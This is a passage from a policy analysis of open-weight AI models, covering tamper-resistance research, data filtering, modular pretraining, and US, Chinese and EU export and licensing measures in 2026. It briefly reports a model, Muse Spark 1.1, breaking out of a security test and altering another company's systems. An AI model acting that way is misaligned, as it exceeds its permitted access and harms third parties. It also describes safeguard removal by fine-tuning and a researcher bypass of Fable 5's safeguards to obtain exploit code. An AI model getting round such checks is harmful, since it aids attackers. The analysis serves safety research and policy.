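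Another problem with a fixed list of attacks is that researchers adjust their defences until they pass. When Tamirisa and colleagues found attacks that broke earlier versions of TAR, they added them to their list. This is good practice, but it means the final version had been fitted to many of the attacks it was tested against. Real attackers can look for an attack that isn't on the list, and with open weights they can do so in private, on their own copy, for as long as they like.

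Qi and colleagues want researchers to make limited claims about a model's protection, similar to the security ratings of safes. A TL-15 safe has to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating is useful because it states the tools and the time. A limited claim about a model may not reassure anyone, though, because a burglar has to leave before the police arrive, whereas someone with a downloaded model has no such deadline.

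Researchers also disagree about how to measure how hard a protection is to remove. They usually count fine-tuning steps, but a step can involve a few examples or hundreds, so two studies that both report 1,000 steps may describe very different attacks. They could instead measure tokens, computing power, money or human effort. Money is probably the most useful measure for a policymaker, but the price of an attack changes from year to year as computing gets cheaper.

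H is also hard to measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that someone who always picks the longest answer on the WMDP biology test scores 46% without knowing any biology. A model can learn the same trick, so a rising score after an attack doesn't always mean that dangerous knowledge has returned. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also scored each possible answer separately so that the model couldn't compare them. Neither version of the test shows whether someone could use the model to do anything dangerous in a laboratory.

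Newer testing tools fix some of these faults. *TamperBench* (2026) automatically searches for effective attack settings and checks whether the model remains useful. *TamperTest* measures the model throughout the attack rather than only before and after, and combines the results into one score. Both concentrate on changes to the model, but *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to retrain it. Casper and colleagues conclude that no existing framework covers the full range of tampering.

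### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

TAR is meant to block access to knowledge that a model already has. The alternative is never to teach the model that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some models on all the text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

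The filter's first stage uses a list of terms characteristic of the subject, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. Any document containing fewer than two of these terms stays in the pretraining data. This stage clears about 92% of the data and takes very little computing power. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, is used to select which of the remaining documents to drop. Both stages together used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

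The stricter version skips the classifier and drops every document that the word list catches. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used the classifier to keep harmless documents in the final phase only, which lowered the share removed in that phase to about 5%. Casper and colleagues note that the approach discards many harmless documents. A fairly crude filter was good enough for this experiment, but a developer who wants a model to be good at medicine would need a more precise one.

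The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. When they had to judge each answer to the biology questions separately, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on the dangerous subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models still scored poorly. The researchers estimate that this is more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid the main rival method, had no effect on the filtered models. The evidence is much better than for TAR, although here too the researchers chose the attacks themselves, and they warn that others might work better.

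The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use the missing information if it can look it up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models then did about as well as the unfiltered one. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, stopped them from using the abstracts. But it was not durable, and no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and text supplied in the prompt.

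Someone who already has the right document gets little extra help from a model when the answer is in a single abstract, as it was in this test, because they could read it themselves. A model may help more if the work involves finding, comparing and correctly applying dozens of papers. Human experts are better than beginners at searching for information in their field, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, though they know of no one who has tested this on a large model. If it is true, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant even with a search engine.

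Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it, and are sometimes easier to trick into doing so. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas rudeness or a willingness to obey a harmful request doesn't depend on any particular fact. If so, filtering is much better suited to preventing misuse for biological weapons than for harassment or fraud.

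Computer security is a harder case because attacking a system requires much of the same knowledge as defending it, and both overlap with ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues treat the effect of filtering here as an open question. A developer probably can't remove hacking ability without making the model worse at writing secure code, which is one of the things customers want most.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, to misinform the model rather than just leave it ignorant. This brought no clear benefit and often raised scores on the biology test. They suspect that the model learned enough about the subject's style, even from false documents, to guess better.

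### The price of undoing a filter

The 10,000-step attack took only 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that it cost about $200. At the rental price of $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier for an older chip, the cost is about $100. Either figure is a lower limit on the cost of undoing the filter this way, because the attack failed, but anyone who can pay for this attack can probably pay for one twice as long.

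The essay then estimates how much an attack must cost today for a safeguard to keep out someone with $10,000 for three years. If computing power gets cheaper by a factor of 1.4 per year, the attack must cost about 1.4³ × $10,000, or $27,000. Including better algorithms raises the essay's factor to 4.2 per year and the required cost to roughly $740,000. The second figure is arguably too pessimistic, since most algorithmic progress makes training new models cheaper, which doesn't necessarily make fine-tuning an old one much cheaper. But attackers will not pay more to unlock a protected model than to train an equivalent one without protection, so cheaper training still lowers the maximum protection any safeguard can provide.

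Larger models might be harder to unlock. The essay assumes that the cost follows a power law:

C = C₀ × (N ÷ N₀)ᵏ

C₀ is the cost for a model with N₀ parameters, and k determines how quickly the cost grows with size. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. With a C₀ of $200, the cost for a model of its size would be $80,000 if k is 1 and $4,000 if k is 0.5. Nobody knows the value of k. Each step costs more in a larger model, but larger models need fewer examples to learn, so an attacker may need fewer steps.

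O'Brien and colleagues think the bottleneck could be good training data rather than computing power, since WMDP and its datasets cost over $200,000 to produce and a truly dangerous dataset could be harder to put together. This would be a more lasting obstacle than a $200 computing bill. But an attacker who has collected the documents could also supply them in the prompt, where the filter offers no protection. And as the essay notes, someone who can pay for the laboratory work behind a biological weapon is unlikely to be put off by $10,000.

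### Confining an ability to removable parts

Filtering also has a commercial drawback, because it removes the knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers who have a good reason to ask for it. The developer could train a second, unfiltered model for them, but that would double the cost of training. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) try to produce both versions in a single training run in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The work is from the company AE Studio, with contributors from Anthropic.

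Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject. The output of a layer is the sum of the parts that are switched on:

output = core(input) + m₂ · module₂(input) + … + m_N · module_N(input)

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module is on and always learns, while the core learns only some of the time. On ordinary text the core learns, and a random module is occasionally on too, so that the core works with or without it. Knowledge of virology therefore ends up mostly in its own module. A developer could keep the complete model for vetted customers and delete the module before publishing the rest.

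In their most realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on general text plus four special subjects (virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp). GRAM kept and removed abilities about as well as training five separately filtered models did, with a fifth of the computing power. A developer who wants only two versions would save about half the computing power. Removing the abilities from a finished model worked much worse, because a little fine-tuning mostly brought them back.

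They report results as a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training steps an ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well ÷ its total training steps

A ratio of 1 means the model is as good at a subject as one trained normally on everything, and 0 would mean it has learned nothing useful for that subject. In a smaller test on children's stories, a model scored 0.99 on alien encounters, a topic it kept, and 0.61 on a topic it was supposed to lack. The removed topic scored well above 0 because much of what helps to predict a story about deadlines is ordinary English, which the core learns from everything else. The separation became clearer as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, presumably because larger models learn more that is specific to a subject.

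GRAM had its biggest advantage over filtering when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data, as might happen when a filter overlooks documents. The filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects they weren't supposed to know, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. According to the researchers, once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. No filter catches everything in a real dataset of trillions of tokens, so this may be the most useful result in the paper.

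There is less evidence on tampering. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Larger models resisted this better, which is encouraging for the value of k, but the amount of fine-tuning data also shrank relative to the training data as the models grew. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data to recover some of the ability. They also don't know what happens to the separation when a developer later fine-tunes the model into a chatbot, or whether it holds at the size of a frontier model. Someone could presumably also supply the missing information in the prompt, as with a filtered model.

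### Marks and locks

Developers of hosted models can mark AI-generated content so that others can recognise it. A language model calculates how likely each next word is, and separate software picks one. The developer can make this software favour certain words in a pattern that readers won't notice but a detector can find. People who run the weights themselves also run their own software for picking words, so they can leave the pattern out. Text without a mark may therefore still be AI-generated.

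Some researchers train an identifying mark into the weights, where it is harder to remove. Casper and colleagues report that such marks are still difficult to make both robust and unnoticeable. They may be more useful for identifying models than for identifying content. Together with statistical tests of whether two models share an ancestor, they could help a developer recognise an unlabelled derivative and enforce its licence, but they don't prevent anyone from using the derivative.

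A developer could also publish a model that works only with the developer's cooperation, by keeping some layers on its own servers, tying the model to particular secure hardware, or encrypting the weights. None of these is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently, and all have practical problems. Splitting a model slows it down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. According to Casper and colleagues, existing encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, about a hundred thousand times fewer than Kimi K3 has.

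### What developers of open models did in 2026

As far as outsiders can tell, developers use little of this research. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release. Several developers have mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer filtered the data well or only removed a few websites.

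The best-studied recent case is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it refused none of ten practical tasks that involved developing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than American ones.

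The safety non-profit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 more harshly. The Next Web, relaying a TechCrunch report, writes that the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. These findings can be reconciled with CAISI's, because CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious purpose, while its practical tasks, which GLM-5.2 carried out without objection, did not. The model seems to have learned to refuse requests that state a malicious purpose.

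Both evaluations tested GLM-5.2 as Z.ai published it. CAISI did not try versions with the refusals removed, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Better refusals would have improved the scores but done little to stop a determined attacker. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for the model.

Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, and Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify the model. Two weeks is far too short to retrain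 a large model on filtered data, so fine-tuning could presumably remove any new protection in the weights.

Other companies sell or give away protection that sits outside the model. Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A hospital or school running an open model can install it, which probably prevents a good deal of accidental harm, but someone planning an attack will leave it out.

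## Can governments stop open-weight models from being released or used?

A government can stop companies in its territory from publishing a model, and it can make a model published abroad harder for law-abiding businesses to use. But it has no good way to keep someone who wants a model from getting it once the file is public elsewhere. How much this matters depends on how many governments act and whether the restrictions deter the people those governments worry about.

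### What each legal lever can reach

| Lever | Whom it binds | What it can stop | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing | Developers in that country | The first release of a model | Developers in other countries |
| Export licence | Anyone who sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with foreigners at home | Private transfers, and possibly access to a hosted model | Weights that are already public |
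| Limits on hosting or business use | Cloud companies, model repositories and firms that fear fines | Convenient access and most commercial use | Private machines and foreign hosts |
| Procurement ban | Government agencies and their suppliers | Official use | Everyone else |
| Sanctions | Anyone who deals with a named foreign developer | Payments, contracts and partnerships | Free downloads, which require no dealings |
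| Chip controls | Chipmakers, cloud companies and their customers | Training and serving large models | Smuggling, rival chips and models that already exist |

China could ban publication quickly. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) says Beijing can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, through the law or by other means. The US government would probably need a new statute, and would have to defend it in court. In early 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban the import of AI models from China and their export to China, including open models. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that such controls would end open access by forcing developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. People would also evade the controls through theft and intermediaries, as they already do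 with the controls on chips.

MacCarthy wants mandatory safety reviews, while Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that don't achieve their aims, but both favor acting on the companies that provide access to models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise thinks export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Models that fit on a laptop don't need a host, so limits on hosting should work best for the largest models, such as Kimi K3, which most users have to run on rented machines.

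Sanctions restrict the use of open-weight models only indirectly. US officials often mention the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that nobody may supply with American technology without a licence. The list formally covers what people send to a listed company, not what they take from it. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, nevertheless describes a listing as effectively blocking American access to a laboratory's technology. Commerce listed Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025, but the department's own testing centre still downloaded and assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026. A listing makes corporate lawyers wary of the company's technology, and that may be its main effect on use.

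Treasury sanctions could go further and forbid Americans from doing any business with a developer. This would especially hurt large companies that host Kimi K3, because they need a separate agreement with Moonshot and could no longer sign one. However, the main US sanctions law doesn't let the president restrict trade in "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights count.

Procurement bans are the easiest restriction for a government to impose, since it decides what it buys. In their foreword to a November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove it. This is a good argument for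 keeping Chinese models out of critical public systems early on, but it is less convincing for ordinary businesses. Although replacing a model can be laborious, it doesn't involve taking equipment off cell towers, and customers who run the weights on their own machines don't need the supplier's engineers to maintain them.

Chip controls avoid the problem of copying because chips are physical objects. Only a few companies can make the best ones, and training a frontier model takes many thousands of them. Commerce first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In November 2026 it also issued rules on renting such chips remotely, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported.

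The effect of these controls is hard to measure. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes China as constrained by them "to some extent". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, call them a cautionary tale, because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening. They also note that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, to about 61% of usage among its top models. That growth reflects price more than ability, and neither it nor the narrowing gap shows how good Chinese models would be if their developers could buy any chip.

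Chip controls may make Chinese models weaker but also make their developers more likely to publish them, a side effect that supporters of the controls rarely discuss. A company short of chips struggles to serve customers while it trains its next model, and Webster counts this among the reasons Chinese start-ups give their weights away. Moonshot, for example, ran out of computing capacity three days after launching Kimi K3.

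### Why US export law exempts published weights

American export controls are unusually broad. Cremean (2026) describes them as federal rules on the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. But they have long excluded published information, meaning anything the public can get and freely share. An engineer may need a licence to email an unpublished design to a colleague abroad, but not to put a textbook on sale. A licence only makes sense while the owner can still choose who receives the information, and requiring one before publication would raise free-speech problems.

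The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied this distinction to AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published the rule in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule created a new category of controlled technology for the weights of the most advanced closed models and required a licence to send them to users in any country, with an exception for companies headquartered in certain close allies. The bureau argued that such models could help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and serve foreign militaries. It added that weights stored abroad could be stolen even from a trustworthy company in an allied country.

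According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the control applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which the bureau treated as a reasonable proxy for performance. A common approximation gives a sense of the scale:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text

Training a model that uses a trillion parameters for every token reaches the threshold of 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. But many recent models use only a small part of their network for each token. If a model has trillions of parameters but uses 100 billion at a time, training it on 30 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a fifth of the threshold.

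Open-weight models were exempt no matter how much computing power was used to train them. The bureau thought the benefits of letting people publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since a foreign government could download that open-weight model instead. Just Security adds a political reason: California's legislature had provoked an intense backlash by including open models in a safety bill, which the governor vetoed.

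The exemption makes sense as a way to protect secrets from theft. But it is very odd if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities away from adversaries, because a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Delhi but not to publish them for anyone to download.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so it was never tested in practice. The administration argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with countries that faced limits on chips. The withdrawal had little to do with open weights, and the older chip controls remained in force.

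### The June 2026 directive

Thirteen months later, the same administration used export law against a model whose weights were not public. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them.

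The government learned of their report and sent Anthropic a directive on 12 June. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order was based on nationality rather than location because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California much like shipping it to that person's country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

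The order took effect immediately. Anthropic did not know its customers' citizenship and could not reliably check it in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Checking account holders would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig points out that businesses had built the models into their own software, so a foreign employee could use Fable through a sales tool or coding program without logging in to Anthropic.

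The legal basis was also weaker than the speed of events suggests. Before 2026, Commerce had advised companies that letting a customer use software on a remote server was generally not an export, because the customer never receives a copy. Anthropic complied without waiting for a court to decide.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic called it narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence. It argued that applying the same standard to every frontier developer would essentially halt new releases, though it supports letting the government block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. A senior administration official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

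The controls ended on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in return the company promised to find and repair security problems, to work on standards for later models, and to tell the government about any malicious activity it detects. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. Users regained access to Fable on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

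Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same task to several other models, and that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable and wrote the same demonstration. If that is right, the US government had removed an ability from a supervised service while anyone could still get it by downloading Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in this result. The government may also have feared that a better bypass would expose more dangerous abilities, since Mythos is far more capable at hacking than Kimi K2.7. But the directive worked on Anthropic only because Anthropic still controlled the weights. A similar letter to Moonshot would have achieved nothing, even if Moonshot had been an American company willing to comply, because Kimi K2.7's weights were already public.

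Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the directive also helped China. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that no border could cut off, and Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised frontier ability "without the risk of export controls". They describe this as the market's response to the directive. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 long before, so the directive can only have influenced the timing and the advertising. Still, losing Fable overnight gave foreign companies a reason to want their own copy of a model's weights.

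### Are model weights speech?

An American law requiring permission to publish weights would almost certainly end up in court, and the closest precedent is about encryption. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government classified such software as a munition and told him he needed a licence to publish the source code. He sued in 1995. A federal district judge ruled the next year that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The panel held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule requiring official permission before speaking, because officials could refuse for almost any reason and applicants had no prompt way to challenge a refusal in court.

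*Bernstein v. United States* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before they had reheard it. The panel had also stressed that its ruling was narrow and that not all software is expressive. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A third agreed in 2001 but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did.

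Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. Bernstein's colleagues could read Snuffle and learn how it worked, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. No person wrote the weights, and their main use is to make a computer do something. Still, researchers learn from examining and altering weights, and a developer that publishes them is sharing the result of its research. The Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that the Post Office could not require Americans to request delivery of communist propaganda mailed from abroad. A ban on downloading Chinese weights might therefore infringe Americans' right to receive information, even if Moonshot has no rights under the American constitution.

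Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Judging by the Bernstein panel's objections, these would be a short deadline for officials to decide, precise grounds for refusal and quick review by a judge. These protections seem sensible, and would also address much of what Anthropic complained about in June. They would give the government somewhat less flexibility, and judges would have to assess evidence about dangerous abilities that officials may want to keep secret.

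The constitutional problem mostly affects bans on publishing and downloading. A government doesn't restrict speech when it chooses its own suppliers or limits chip sales, and rules for commercial hosting fall in between. American policy is therefore likely to rely on these other measures, whatever officials think of open weights.

### Washington and Chinese models in late 2026

In July, the administration was reportedly considering Entity List designations, limits on procurement, and public security warnings from the National Security Agency and the national cyber director's office. But by mid-October it had not added any Chinese developer to the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the subject, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes a combination of procurement bans, technical defences by American companies,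 and support for American open-weight models.

In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) cites Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The proposal was meant to discourage use without a new restriction that would anger industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether it was gaining support. Disclosure would probably embarrass well-known consumer brands. It would not stop anyone who wants to use a model for an attack, so it only makes sense as a measure against economic dependence or hidden flaws in the models.

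The House committee's report, published two days after that story, found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, that much of this use is hard to track, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. Its recommendations come under five headings, none of which is a general ban. The first is to build a competitive American alternative, and the others cover finding out which models people are running, sharing information on threats, punishing illicit extraction from American models, and agreeing on rules with allies.

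An executive order of 2 June called for voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release, focused on cybersecurity. The programme began in August with few public details, but MacCarthy reports that it apparently excludes open-weight models, including Chinese ones and those from American companies such as Meta and Reflection AI. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of small technology companies, which opposed restrictions on Chinese models and won a broader exemption than they needed.

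MacCarthy's best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke out of a badly configured security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and under the reported rules this would exempt it from a review that a closed version would face. That seems backwards, since after an accident Meta could repair a closed model but not the copies of an open one that others had downloaded.

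Defenders of the exclusion reply that testing an open-weight model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, for example by fine-tuning, but a closed model's provider can notice and respond. A stronger reply is that testers can remove the refusals themselves and measure the model's underlying abilities. Those abilities are what the government needs to know about before release, because anyone can then modify the model.

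### China's draft export controls

During 2026 it became less certain that China would keep publishing open-weight models regardless of what the United States does, as supporters of open weights often assume. In early July, China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the options went as far as barring public release. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) connects the talks to growing concern in Beijing about how well its own companies' models can hack. Ten days later, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech that also called for early-warning and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

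Webster thinks the speech suggests that the government hasn't made up its mind. Open releases have brought China goodwill, business for its cloud companies and a way to undercut expensive American models. Webster doubts that the government will end them out of fear of dissidents, because a dissident with a powerful model would still have to reach people through networks that the state monitors closely. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible reason.

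On 16 October two Chinese ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the criteria for large models include training with 10²⁶ operations, having at least 2 trillion parameters, and ranking in the global top ten in certain assessments. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would meet the parameter criterion. Other entries cover systems by what they can do. The draft would prohibit exports of tools for generating malicious code and restrict exports of tools for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also forbid exporting the core technology of models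 trained on sensitive national data.

The draft exempts foreign customers who use a Chinese model through an app or programming interface, as well as anything already public through an open-source release. It therefore wouldn't cover Kimi K3, which is already public, but Moonshot might need a licence before it could upload the model's successor to an American site. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The effect of the licence requirement depends on whether officials ever refuse a licence. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS sees a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November.

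China's draft would restrict the transfer of the technology itself but leave hosted services alone, which is nearly the reverse of the American approach. In June, the US government restricted a hosted service but could do nothing about published weights. A consultant quoted by EconoTimes thinks China aims to keep intellectual property and research in the country while selling access abroad. That motive is as much commercial as safety-related, but the draft would still push Chinese developers toward the closed business model.

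### The European Union's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models offered in Europe, wherever the developer is based. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that regulators and business customers can otherwise demand. It must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The Commission interprets "free and open" strictly, so Kimi K3's licence probably wouldn't qualify, because it sets a condition for large hosting businesses.

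The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the American and Chinese thresholds. Developers of such models must test them against attacks, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The EU has therefore written into law what MacCarthy wants for the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026.

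The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. This is effective for a hosted model, but for published weights it only amounts to taking down the official page. A fine may also be hard to collect from a start-up with no European office. *Beyond the Binary*, a paper from a Brussels think tank, concluded that existing frameworks were not equipped for models that nobody can recall. But the Act's duties apply before release, when a developer can still change its plans, and they should influence companies such as Mistral and Meta, which have staff and customers in Europe.

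### Does one holdout defeat everyone else's ban?

The usual argument against restrictions is that any country that keeps publishing makes the others' bans pointless. A simple model shows when this is true. Suppose n developers could build a model with some dangerous ability, a ban binds k of them, and each of the rest publishes with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

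If ten developers each have an independent 30% chance of publishing a model's weights, the chance that at least one does is 97%. A ban that binds five of them lowers this to 83%, and a ban that binds nine lowers it to 30%. These numbers are invented, but for most plausible numbers, a ban that covers half the developers achieves very little, and most of the benefit comes from the last few to join.

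This favours the sceptics as long as the United States acts alone. But developers don't decide independently of their governments, and the ones near the frontier are mostly in two countries. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission counts several organisations near the frontier in both the United States and China. The European Union would have to take part because of Mistral, and a few others might matter. Many of the apparent exceptions depend on another developer's model. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates and one from the city government of Rio de Janeiro, and all three build on Alibaba's Qwen. If Alibaba stopped publishing, these governments would have no newer Qwen to build on.

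An agreement between two or three governments could therefore cover nearly everyone who can train a frontier model from scratch. It would also be unusually easy to monitor because, although a country can train a model in secret, other governments would see a prohibited release within hours. The most likely way to cheat would be to stage a leak. Leaks also happen easily by accident, as with LLaMA, so the parties would have to make developers guard their weights.

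Getting China to agree is the difficult part. Publishing weights wins customers from the leader, so it is most attractive to whoever is behind, which for now is China. American officials would in effect be asking China to give up a successful strategy while they continue to restrict its access to chips. MacCarthy suggests using access to the American market as leverage, by making every model, open or closed, pass the same safety tests. He adds that the current exclusion of open models removes this incentive. In September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, so they at least have somewhere to discuss an agreement. Neither gains from a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, and Beijing has begun drafting controls without an agreement.

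The number of capable developers is small now but will grow, because training a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year. An agreement that covers nearly all of them at first will therefore cover a smaller share later unless more countries join. Even a successful agreement would delay the spread of an ability rather than prevent it.

### Where restricted users would go

Restrictions can also make matters worse by moving people to places where nobody is watching. If the government forbids American companies to host Kimi K3, their ordinary customers will probably switch to another model. A customer with bad intentions may go to a foreign host or rent machines to run the model on, and the American host loses its chance to notice the misuse.

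MacCarthy accepts that a ban would drive dangerous models underground but considers this a success, because ordinary people would find them as unattractive as anything else on the dark web. This is probably right for casual misuse, as Civitai's removal of celebrity models suggests, but the inconvenience is much less likely to deter someone already prepared to commit a serious crime. How much oversight would be lost depends on how much hosts provide today, and Hugging Face's record suggests that some provide very little.

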